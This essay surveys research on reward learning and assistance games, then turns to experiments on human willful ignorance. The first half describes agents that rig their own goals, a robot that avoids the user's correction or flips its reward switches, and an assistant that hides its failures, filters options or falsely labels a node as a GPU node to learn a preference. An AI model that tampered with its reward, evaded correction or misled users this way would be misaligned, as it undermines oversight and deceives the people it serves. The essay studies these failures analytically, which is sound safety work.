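Good's proof works because the value of looking and the value of not looking contain the same terms. Leaving out the cost of moving, the learner here compares

$$\max_a\big[\tfrac12R_B(a)+\tfrac12R_D(a)\big]=5\qquad\text{with}\qquad\max_a R_D(a)=1.$$

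The first is the best result the learner can get if it doesn't ask, and the second is the best it can get if it does, each under a different goal. The learner has broken the condition that an agent's actions must not change the fact it is learning about.

The same learner would welcome real evidence about the parents' answers, and would use it to decide which answer to receive. Suppose that all four combinations of answers are equally likely and that the learner could overhear, for free and without this counting as asking, what each parent would say. It would then ask a parent who would say "banker", or ask nobody if neither would. Its expected reward, by its own estimate, would rise from 5.2 to about 8.5, and it would pursue money every time.

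This makes the fault harder to find than the faults of agents that turn down evidence because of doubts or attitudes to risk. Averaging the reward over the goals that each history might produce gives a single fixed reward function for histories, which the learner maximises perfectly well. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can deduce from this combined function whether the learning process behind it is riggable, so one has to examine the process itself.

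### When the average stays the same

An unriggable process keeps the learner's average goal fixed, much as a Bayesian's possible future beliefs average out to its current belief. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that this isn't enough to stop an agent from manipulating its goal. A coin toss decides which side the agent will play, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. With or without the swap, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

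The average doesn't show which goal the agent gets in which situation, and the agent can gain by changing how they are matched. It can also gain by refusing a goal. Suppose it would win only 30% of its games against a strong opponent, but could keep an equal mixture of the two goals whatever the coin shows. The mixture is worth 0.5 in every game, because any loss under one goal is an equal gain under the other, so the agent would prefer the mixture to playing to win.

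Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same average goals, and so the same best behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. An unriggable learner therefore acts as if it were learning facts, but these may not be facts that anyone wanted it to learn. For example, when the parents' answers are independent, the matching process gives a family where both would say "banker" the goal $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$, which penalises success as a doctor. Where the parents disagree, the goal is half of each. If the mother says "banker", these two kinds of family are equally likely, so their goals average to $R_B$, as the child's rule requires.

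The best policy for an unriggable process never *sacrifices reward with certainty*. A policy does this if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the learner might end up with.

A riggable process can lead to exactly this waste. Take the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother now costs 1, whatever the goal turns out to be:

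| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by $R_B$ | 9 | 10 |
| Judged by $R_D$ | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both rows. But a child who asks the mother will be judged by $R_B$ and a child who asks the father by $R_D$, so the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. The grid learner also chose an option that was worse under either goal when it walked to the mother and back, since going straight to the money would have scored 0.4 higher.

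Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes it sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the rule that connects histories to goals but substitutes different reward functions, in a way that preserves averages. To see why a riggable process always has such a relabelling, suppose that acts $a$ and $a'$ lead to different average goals, and that the substitutes all score $a$ 1 point lower than $a'$. The goal that follows from $a$ can then give $a$ a score of 1 and $a'$ a score of 2, while the goal that follows from $a'$ gives them −1 and 0. The learner scores each act by the goal that follows from it, so it compares 1 for $a$ with 0 for $a'$ and picks $a$, even though every candidate goal ranks $a$ lower.

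The theorem shows that the defect is in how the process connects actions to goals, and that some set of goals will always expose it. The theorem doesn't imply that a riggable learner will waste reward with the goals it actually has.

### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain it with three instructions that one might give a new machine:

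- Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The machine can't change what is in the envelope, so it can only find out.
- Maximise the reward function that will be in this envelope in an hour's time. The machine can write its own.
- Maximise the reward function that would have been in this envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned you on. The machine can still write something and put it in the envelope, but this won't help, because its own note is no evidence of what people would have written without it.

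The last instruction generalises. The designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and ask what goal the original process would have produced if the machine had followed it:

$$P(R\mid\eta,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

The result depends on the environment $\mu$ and on $\pi_0$, but not on what the machine actually does. In the grid, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the counterfactual learner treats her answer as correct. It still asks her when it needs to. When the parents' answers are independent, it doesn't ask the father, even though he could answer sooner, because only the mother's answer is evidence about its goal.

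### Following the arrows

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own reward function. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for other events and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

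In the child's case, arrows run from the choice of parent to the answer, from the answer to the goal, and from the goal to the reward. In an uninfluenceable process, no arrow runs from the child's choice to the goal. The answer can then affect the reward only through the child's later decisions, so the child's only reason to influence the answer is to make it more informative. A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

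Everitt and colleagues apply this to a grid in which a robot should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its reward function starts out wrong, and rewards rocks instead. If the robot passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the error. The robot can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. Everitt and colleagues work out the best policy for several designs:

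| What the robot maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it receives | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by its present reward function, foreseeing that a correction would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward by its present reward function, planning as if its later behaviour would never change | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds |
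| Reward by what the user really wants, with the user's correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Reward by what the user would have chosen under a safe default policy | Predicts this and collects diamonds |

The first robot illustrates a general result. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves that an agent that maximises the reward it observes will always prefer to take control of the reward if doing so always yields the maximum and every way of doing the task yields less on average. The second robot avoids correction because it knows that correction works. The third ignores this fact, so it doesn't avoid correction, but it also can't prepare for a change in its goal.

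The last two robots are uninfluenceable learners. The one that treats the correction as evidence is a value learner, and its good behaviour depends on a model of how the user's messages relate to what the user wants. The robot can't learn this model from experience because it never observes what the user wants, so designers have to supply the model. They often assume that people usually choose what is better for them, but this can be false of someone the robot has misled or pressured. If the model is wrong, the robot may dismiss a real correction as noise, as the confident hotel assistant did with Alice's refusal.

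An uninfluenceable learner can also have too strong an incentive to seek information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. The learning process remains uninfluenceable because the agent isn't trying to get any particular answer, but the definition includes no protection for the user.

### What has to be settled beforehand

Armstrong and colleagues admit that their remedy requires designers to work out many details rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that a machine can't satisfy through a trick. They also expect any process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". People modify a machine in response to what it does, so its actions affect which goal it ends up with.

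This is a serious drawback, because people often discover what is wrong with a goal by watching a machine pursue it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, writing a safe reward function for a very capable agent before it starts work takes a prohibitive amount of information. The paper estimates this at millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The basic proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but a second version allows the agent to generalise within groups of similar outcomes. The paper's possible solution is to update the reward function continually while the agent works, which is the setting in which Armstrong and colleagues found their pitfalls.

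The two results conflict less than they seem to. An uninfluenceable process has to fix in advance how the machine will find out its goal, but not the goal itself. "Do what the mother would have said" is a short instruction, however complicated her wishes are. The amount of information that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calculates applies to her wishes. The machine can learn these as it goes along, provided its behaviour doesn't determine what they are.

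With the counterfactual remedy, however, the choice of default policy can exclude the most useful corrections. If the default is that nobody turns the machine on, nobody would have seen it make a mistake, so the goal it would have learned under that default includes no response to one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore a real update if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. A default of cautious activity under supervision would allow more corrections, but would also give the machine's imagined behaviour more influence over the goal.

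People's preferences may also change as they interact with a machine, leaving no fixed preferences for it to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) measures a system's influence against what would have happened if it had done nothing, but notes that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. It finds no clear way to avoid undesirable influence while keeping the system capable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that a system will have some influence and proposes limits on how far it may shift a person's preferences or beliefs, though someone must still decide where to set those limits.

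Predicting what people would have done also raises a technical difficulty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends asking an AI predictor what would happen if its output had no effect on the world, for instance because someone deleted the output at once. The predictor then gains nothing by using its answer to shape events. But the imagined situation may contradict the data the predictor learned from, as when it is asked what a mother would say if her child had never been born. Such a situation has zero probability, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined, so the predictor could give any answer.

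A recent proposal for training such predictors keeps much of the idea of uninfluenceable learning. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor only on a fixed set of data, so that the effects of its predictions never feed back into its training. They call this "consequence-invariant" training. Roughly, if future events are reshuffled in any way that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged, the training must treat the reshuffled predictor the same as the original. They prove that an ideal Bayesian predictor has the corresponding symmetry. The training data would also record most statements in the form "someone claimed this", so that the predictor learns to explain a sentence expressing a goal rather than adopt the goal. The child's learning rule instead turns "you should be a banker" directly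 into a goal.

Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to test from a system's behaviour whether its training had this property. Their argument also covers only the predictor, which people could still build into an agent with a badly designed goal.

Hudson's transformed goals let people change a machine's goal while it runs. The machine has no reason to steer the change because it receives its reward before it acts. Hudson proves that this timing removes the incentive to tamper even if training goes wrong and the machine comes to value the reward signal itself.

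This scheme can be applied to the grid by treating the parents' answers as changes of goal. The learner starts with an equal mix of the two goals and values every action as if it would ignore any change. Going straight to the money is then worth 4.9, and going by way of the father is worth 4.7. The small bonus for accepting changes is the same either way. The learner has no reason to prefer the parent with the easier answer, and if one of them called out a correction, it would accept it. But it also has no reason to ask, so it takes the money. If both parents would have said "doctor", its true reward is −0.1, the same as for the learner that refused to find out.

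## An assistant that changes what a person sees

The child can pick an easy career because the choice of parent decides what the goal will be. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant whose only aim is to get a person what they already want, and which can't change what the person wants. The assistant may still have reason to hide or misdescribe things to the person, and in one case it does this to learn more about its objective.

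The setting is an assistance game, as in the Minecraft experiment, but with partial observation: the person and the assistant each see only part of the world. The assistant's actions can affect what the person sees. A pair of plans, one for each player, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected value.

Defining interference requires a way to compare signals. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone with the first could produce the second from it, by deleting parts or adding random errors, without knowing anything else about the world. By this standard, a 90% accurate weather forecast is more informative than an 80% accurate one. An action is *observation interference* if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal. Closing the shutters in a storm blocks the view but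 isn't interference, because leaving them open would let the rain in.

In the paper's simplest example, an assistant installs CUDA, a package that lets programs use graphics processors, on a remote machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. A programmer then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average value rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, but training on people's feedback can reward a system for hiding them.

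Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information, meaning that the person can work out everything the assistant observes from their own observations. As in Good's proof, a person who sees more can always ignore the extra information.

### Hiding options to pass on what the assistant knows

The result changes when the assistant knows something the programmer doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of the ten versions of CUDA. Only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work, but she doesn't. It can't tell her, but it can remove versions from the list. Installing an available version that works is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

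If two of six available versions work, a programmer who sees the full list has a one in three chance of picking a good one. If the assistant removes the four that don't work, she is certain to succeed. Removing them is interference, because showing the full list would have the same effect on the machine and tell her more about what is available. Yet every optimal pair of plans involves removing versions. The programmer doesn't need to know that any were removed, since she can take the list at face value and install anything on it.

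This is consistent with the principle that more information never hurts, because the short list contains information that the full list lacks. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the short list which ones work. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference a second time, for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world would give more information to a person *who knows which policy the assistant is following*. The filter doesn't interfere by this definition. An assistant can also interfere by doing nothing. Suppose a person is watching an assistant that knows a door is locked. Trying the handle would show her that the door is locked without changing anything, so leaving the handle alone withholds information.

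Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of plans in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this second sense. They also show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant hides things, which is why they call this interference rather than deception. But users of real software often don't know what it filters out. A programmer who doesn't know about the filter will conclude that only two versions are available. She installs the right one, but she might later give a colleague wrong advice.

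### Hiding details from someone who makes mistakes

An assistant may also hide information because the person chooses badly, even if the assistant has no private information. In the paper's example, a programmer must run a command with one of two settings. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the manual, which gives the right setting and its value, or a short summary, which gives only the right setting.

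Someone who never made mistakes would get 4 on average with either document. Emmons and colleagues instead assume that the programmer makes mistakes according to the same $e^{\beta R}$ rule as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' learner, so a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If the right setting is worth $d$ more than the wrong one, she picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$. With $\beta=1$, the two documents are worth

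$$V_{\text{summary}}=\frac{4}{1+e^{-4}}\approx 3.93,\qquad V_{\text{manual}}=\frac12\cdot\frac{7}{1+e^{-7}}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 3.86.$$

| What she reads | Value she expects from the right setting | Chance she picks it | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the setting matters a lot | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when it matters little | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

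The average of the last two rows is 3.86, so the assistant should show her the summary. The manual does harm because she sometimes learns from it that little is at stake, and she then picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. She could do as well with the manual as with the summary by ignoring the values, and someone who met the conditions of Good's theorem would do at least that well. Emmons and colleagues explain the summary's advantage intuitively by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't use the manual's length.

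The argument for the summary is weak, because its advantage is only 0.07 and never exceeds 0.09 at any $\beta$. If $\beta$ is below about 0.77, the manual is better. At $\beta = 0.1$, the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because a very erratic chooser does better if she can tell which decisions matter most. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that when the extra information only concerns how much better the best option is, withholding it helps people who are accurate enough but never helps people who are erratic enough. The assistant therefore needs a good estimate of how error-prone its user is, or it may hide something useful.

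### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues combine private information and human error in a simulated shopping game. Each of five products has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees only the first quality of each product. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can communicate only by hiding products. The person then chooses among the remaining products, judging them only by the first quality, with errors that follow the same model.

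The assistant's best strategy, if it has to hide a fixed number of products, is to hide those whose second quality is lowest, counting any it can't see as 0.5. Each product it hides raises the average second quality of those that remain, but also leaves the person with fewer to choose from. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting and varied $\beta$ from 0.01, which is almost random, to 100, which is almost perfect. The strategy also allows an exact calculation of the average results for a perfectly accurate person and for one who chooses at random:

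| Products hidden | Accurate person, assistant sees none | Accurate person, assistant sees two | Accurate person, assistant sees all five | Random person, assistant sees two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

An assistant that sees nothing extra should hide nothing, as the theorem predicts. One that sees the second quality of two products should hide one product from an accurate person, and one that sees it for all five should hide two or three. If the person chooses at random, the assistant should hide four of the five products, and so make the decision itself. An assistant that underestimates its user's judgement would do the same to someone who could have chosen well.

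Hiding products also works less well than telling the person about them. If the assistant could tell an accurate person all five second qualities, the average result would be 1.48, compared with 1.42 from the best filter.

An experiment suggests that narrowing people's options can help them even when they can see what has been ruled out. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a wildfire on a ten-by-ten map, putting out one burning square at a time. An AI program scored the burning squares and faded out the ones it rated well below the best. Players could still see the faded squares but couldn't select them. With the best setting for how many squares to leave open, players scored 29.65% higher than people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the program playing alone.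 The second figure is small, but it means the players' own judgement added something. This was one simple game, and the players had no choice about accepting the filter.

### Misdescribing a choice to learn from it

So far the assistant has interfered to improve the person's decision. It can also interfere to get better information about what the person wants.

A programmer is choosing between two computers (nodes) in a shared cluster. Some nodes are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether the node is GPU or CPU, and a little about the brand of CPU. The assistant knows neither preference. It watches her choose, and later has to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. Getting what she prefers is worth 1 today and 10 later.

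Today both nodes are CPU nodes, one of each brand. If the assistant describes them correctly, she picks her favourite brand, and her choice reveals nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. If both preferences are equally likely, the assistant will later choose correctly half the time, for an average of 5.

Suppose the assistant instead describes one of the two as a GPU node. She picks that one if she prefers GPUs and the other if she doesn't. She gets her favourite brand only by luck, so today's choice is worth 0.5 on average. But the assistant has learned her more important preference and will get the later choice right.

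| What happens | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant describes the nodes correctly | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| It describes one as a GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| It describes them correctly, and she signals her preference in code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| It describes them correctly and asks what she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11, minus the cost of asking |

The code in the third row might be "take the first node if you prefer GPUs and the second if you don't". Emmons and colleagues show that if she can't send messages, every optimal pair of plans involves either a false description or a code of this kind. They consider the code implausible because she would have to agree on it beforehand and then ignore which node she wants.

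This assistant's learning process is what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable. Its false label doesn't affect what the programmer prefers. The assistant steers the evidence only to get more of it, not to get a particular answer, since "GPU" and "CPU" are equally useful to it. But unlike the robot that tries out options for someone still learning their tastes, it learns more by making the programmer believe something false.

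The trick can work even on someone who knows about it. Suppose that half the time she gets a real choice between a GPU node and a CPU node, and the rest of the time the assistant invents the choice by putting a false label on one of two nodes at random. Choosing by the label gets her the type she prefers when the label is true and makes no difference on average when it is false, so she should choose as if it were true. Her choice will therefore still reveal her preference.

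### What the honest alternatives require

Emmons and colleagues consider the case where both sides can send free messages detailed enough to convey everything they privately know. They prove that there is then an optimal pair of plans in which the assistant doesn't interfere in either sense, and the person takes what they see at face value and picks what they like best. In the cluster example, the assistant asks and the programmer answers. In the software versions example, the assistant tells her which two work.

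Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text messages, because real messages take time to write and read, and the two sides may misunderstand each other. Few assistants meet the condition of having no private information, either. Chatbots already search the web and return only a summary, so they have usually read more than their users see.

The remaining way to avoid interference is for the person to respond optimally to whatever the assistant does, which is very demanding. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that a person's best action in an assistance game generally depends on what the assistant currently believes about them. What the assistant learns from an action also depends on the person's whole plan, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. The programmer would have to keep track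 of all this while choosing a computer. Finding an optimal pair of plans is hard even for a machine, since no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. It is probably easier if the two sides share everything they know, which is another reason to let them talk.

Researchers have made progress on simpler versions of the problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn near-optimal plans over many rounds. In each round, the person sees some private information and acts, and then the assistant responds. But one of these methods is meant for the person, who may not follow it. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise list accurate modelling of users' behaviour among the main difficulties in applying assistance games to more complex tasks.

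These results all also assume that nobody else is involved. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds an opponent who hears whatever the AI reveals. In some of its games, an AI can help a defender without helping an attacker if it reveals only part of what it knows, but not if it reveals everything. In others, an informed AI that shares the defender's objective leaves the defender worse off, because the attacker anticipates what the AI will communicate and changes tactics.

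### When a person would object

In the cluster calculation, the false label raises the programmer's total from 6 to 10.5, which gives her no reason to object to it. But the calculation leaves out how she feels about being misled and what else she might do because of the false belief. If she thinks she has a GPU node, she may start a program that can't run on the node she has.

Suppose these things reduce her payoff by $m$, and answering a question reduces it by $c$. The false label is then worth $10.5-m$ and asking is worth $11-c$, so the label is better only if $c>0.5+m$. That seems unlikely here, since answering one question about whether she prefers GPUs takes a few seconds. Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant with many decisions to make can't keep asking. That is true, but in their example a single question would reveal the same lasting preference as the false label. The label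 has a real advantage only if the assistant has a great many preferences to learn, or if people can't say accurately what they would choose.

*We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) describes an experiment by the dating site OkCupid in which asking would not have helped. The site told pairs of users whom its formula rated a 30% match that they were a 90% match, to find out whether its ratings predicted anything or whether people liked each other because the site had told them they would. The users sent more first messages, and more of them went on to exchange at least four messages, the site's threshold for a real conversation. The site also told some good matches that they were bad ones. Afterwards it gave everyone the correct figures.

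One commenter pointed out that people might keep writing to each other because they trusted the rating, without liking each other any better. The same problem affects the false GPU label. The programmer's choice reveals her preference only if she believes the label enough to act on it, and an assistant that overestimates her trust will misread her choice.

Dalton (2014) reports in *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea* that many users were outraged and felt like lab rats. The comments under Rudder's post were more mixed. Some readers didn't mind or found the results interesting. One accepted the site's earlier experiments with hiding photos or profile text but objected to the false ratings: "You're just lying to people." Another regretted turning people down because of their percentages.

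Controlled experiments show more clearly when people object to a well-meant lie. In a study from *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018), 192 people received a message about a coin toss, supposedly from another participant who had nothing to gain. Whether the message was true affected which prize the recipient was likely to get. The recipients then learned the truth and rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7.

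| What the lie did for the recipient | Rating of a sender who lied | Rating of an honest sender |
|---|---|---|
| Gave them two lottery tickets instead of one | 4.54 | 3.99 |
| Replaced one gamble with another that people like equally well on average | 3.62 | 4.94 |

The first difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the second is large. Lupoli calls a lie of the second kind *paternalistic*, because the liar has to assume what is good for the other person. In seven studies with 2,260 participants in total, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) found that people disliked paternalistic lies even when they got the outcome they preferred. Participants thought such liars lacked good intentions, violated their autonomy and misjudged their preferences.

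The false GPU label is a paternalistic lie in this sense. The assistant has to assume that the later choice matters ten times as much to the programmer as today's, and that she won't mind being misled. It assumes much less when it uses the software filter, because a version that doesn't work is useless to her whatever she prefers, and because the summary contains nothing false.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. This is easy for the filter, which could add a line such as "four incompatible versions hidden", and for the summary, which could link to the manual. It doesn't work for the false label, because a programmer who learns before choosing that both nodes have CPUs will choose by brand. Telling her afterwards, as OkCupid did, may not satisfy her either. According to Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when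 it hurts*, people's resentment fell little when liars explained that they had meant well, but people welcomed deception if they had already made clear that they wanted it. So the assistant could ask in advance for permission to test her occasionally with an invented choice. If she agrees, her choices can still be good evidence even though she knows about the policy, provided that enough of the choices she sees are real. The assistant would still have to correct each false label before she relied on it.

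## People who avoid learning whom their choices hurt

People often choose not to learn something that is available and could be useful, even when no assistant is involved. This is called information avoidance, and it becomes willful ignorance when not knowing also gives someone an excuse for a selfish choice. People avoid some information out of fear or to protect their self-control, but the experiments below concern information about how a choice affects someone else.

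Most of these experiments copy a game from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. One participant, the decider, chooses between option A, which pays the decider $6, and option B, which pays $5. The choice also determines whether an anonymous recipient gets $1 or $5. There are two equally likely versions of the game:

| | Conflicting version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
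| Option A | decider $6, recipient $1 | decider $6, recipient $5 |
| Option B | decider $5, recipient $5 | decider $5, recipient $1 |

The decider doesn't know which version they are playing, but can find out for free by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without clicking it.

Another group played the conflicting version with all the payoffs visible, and 74% gave up a dollar so that the recipient would get four more. When the recipient's payoffs started out hidden, only 37% of the deciders in the conflicting version did so. Larson and Capra (2009) report in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* that, of these deciders, everyone who hadn't looked took the $6, while 75% of those who had looked chose the equal split.

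### Why a generous person should look

Suppose the decider values each dollar that goes to the recipient as much as $\alpha$ dollars of their own. In the conflicting version, A is worth $6+\alpha$ and B is worth $5+5\alpha$, so the decider prefers B if $\alpha$ is above one quarter. A decider who doesn't look should always take A, because the recipient gets $3 on average either way. That is worth $6+3\alpha$. Looking first allows the decider to take A in the aligned version and B in the conflicting one, for an average of $5.5+5\alpha$. For anyone who would choose B in the conflicting version, the value of information is therefore

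$$(5.5+5\alpha)-(6+3\alpha)=2\alpha-\tfrac12,$$

which is positive whenever $\alpha$ is above one quarter. So everyone who would choose the equal split with the payoffs in view should click the button. That suggests at least 74% should have clicked, but only 56% did.

Another decider might not care about the recipient but would pay $2 to avoid feeling bad about knowingly taking the extra dollar at the recipient's expense. With the payoffs in view, A is worth $4 to this decider and B is worth $5, so they choose the equal split, as a generous person would. With the payoffs hidden, taking A without looking is worth $6. Looking is worth only $5.50, because half the time it leads to the equal split, so this decider would pay up to 50 cents not to look.

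Good's theorem doesn't apply here because what the decider learns lowers the value of one of the outcomes. The evidence therefore isn't free in the sense the theorem requires, even though clicking costs nothing.

Dana and colleagues conclude that many people who act fairly when they can see the payoffs do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, build a formal model of an agent who cares about self-image. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review many laboratory and field experiments in which concern for self-image leads people to avoid information and decisions.

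Some evidence fits this account. *Inconvenient Truths* (van der Weele, 2014) finds that more people stay ignorant when the fair option costs them more. It also finds that the size of the recipient's possible benefit has little effect, though a bigger benefit should make the information more valuable to a generous person.

### How common it is

Larson and Capra suspected that people might have stayed ignorant just to save a click and a short wait. They replaced the button with two folders, one labelled "reveal" and one "do not reveal", so that both choices took the same effort, and they arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The result held. 53% stayed ignorant, and in the conflicting version the share choosing the equal split fell from 78% when the payoffs were in view to 22% when people could choose not to see them. But only 54 students took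 part, half of them as recipients, so each percentage is based on very few people.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

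Grossman and Hua examined 14 studies from that meta-analysis that used the game described here and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant, almost the same share as in the original experiment. The rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%, so 45% is a poor prediction for any new setting. They also list studies that found no effect, including one in Norway, one on donations, and some in which participants' decisions involved trust.

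People may avoid learning how their choices affect someone just as often when that person is needier. In *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2025) told some of their Japanese participants that their partner had just lost ¥400 of ¥500 in earnings. About 60% stayed ignorant of how their choice would affect the partner, whether or not they heard this. But those who heard about the loss did not report more sympathy, so the experiment provides little evidence about what people do when they feel sorry for someone.

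### Excuses, laziness, inattention and confusion

People who stay ignorant nearly always take the larger payment, but this doesn't show that their motives are selfish. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* that once the decider has failed to look, for whatever reason, the larger payment is the only sensible choice, so even someone who didn't notice the button would take it.

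Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the motive directly, in six studies with 6,421 participants. In their main comparison, they changed only who received the first payoff. If it goes to a third person instead of the decider, nobody has a selfish choice to excuse, so any remaining ignorance must have another cause. These are the results of their fifth study:

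| Who gets the two payoffs | Share who didn't look |
|---|---|
| The decider and another person | 65% |
| Two other people | 56% |
| The decider gets both | 55% |
| The decider and another person, but the decider must first choose whether to look | 21% |

Removing the need for an excuse lowers ignorance by only 9 points out of 65, or 14%. The deciders in the third row had even more at stake and ignored the information just as often, which addresses the worry that people pay less attention when their own money isn't at stake. Across the six studies, image concerns account for 14% to 34% of the ignorance. Earlier researchers compared the number who don't look with the number who choose selfishly when informed, which would have put the figure at 40% to 56%.

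Confusion about the payoffs probably explains little of the rest. Participants had to pass a comprehension test, and when Exley and Kessler showed them the aligned payoffs directly, 97% picked the option that was better for both people. But someone can understand the payoffs and still not think about why looking would help.

The last row of the table suggests that inattention, laziness and defaults matter a great deal. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014), 45% of deciders stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to avoid learning them. A lazy or inattentive person would go along with any default. But someone looking for an excuse might do the same, because ignorance is a weaker excuse for a person who actively chose it.

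A comparison by Exley and Kessler helps separate these explanations. They gave both payoffs to other people and made A and B equally good for the first recipient, so participants had nothing to excuse and no conflict to avoid. Requiring an active choice still cut the share of participants who stayed ignorant from 45% to 20%, so defaults have a large effect even on people who don't need an excuse.

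Findings on the effect of screen layout conflict. *I Didn’t Know Either* (Hua, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 70% of participants stayed ignorant when the decision whether to learn how their choice would affect others appeared on the same screen as the choice itself. About 30% did when the decision to learn came first on its own screen. But Grossman and Hua report that an earlier pair of experiments, one with each layout, found almost no difference. In Hua's own experiment, participants were more likely to look if Hua told them that most others had looked.

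Tho Pesch and colleagues followed 878 people through several decisions over ten days and compared each person's choices with and without the option to stay ignorant. When dividing money between themselves and a charity, 61% were generous both times and 19% were selfish both times. Another 17% were generous when they saw the charity's payoff and selfish when they could avoid seeing it. But about a quarter of that 17% had chosen to see the payoff, and 3% of the whole sample switched in the opposite direction, so some of the switching is probably inconsistency.

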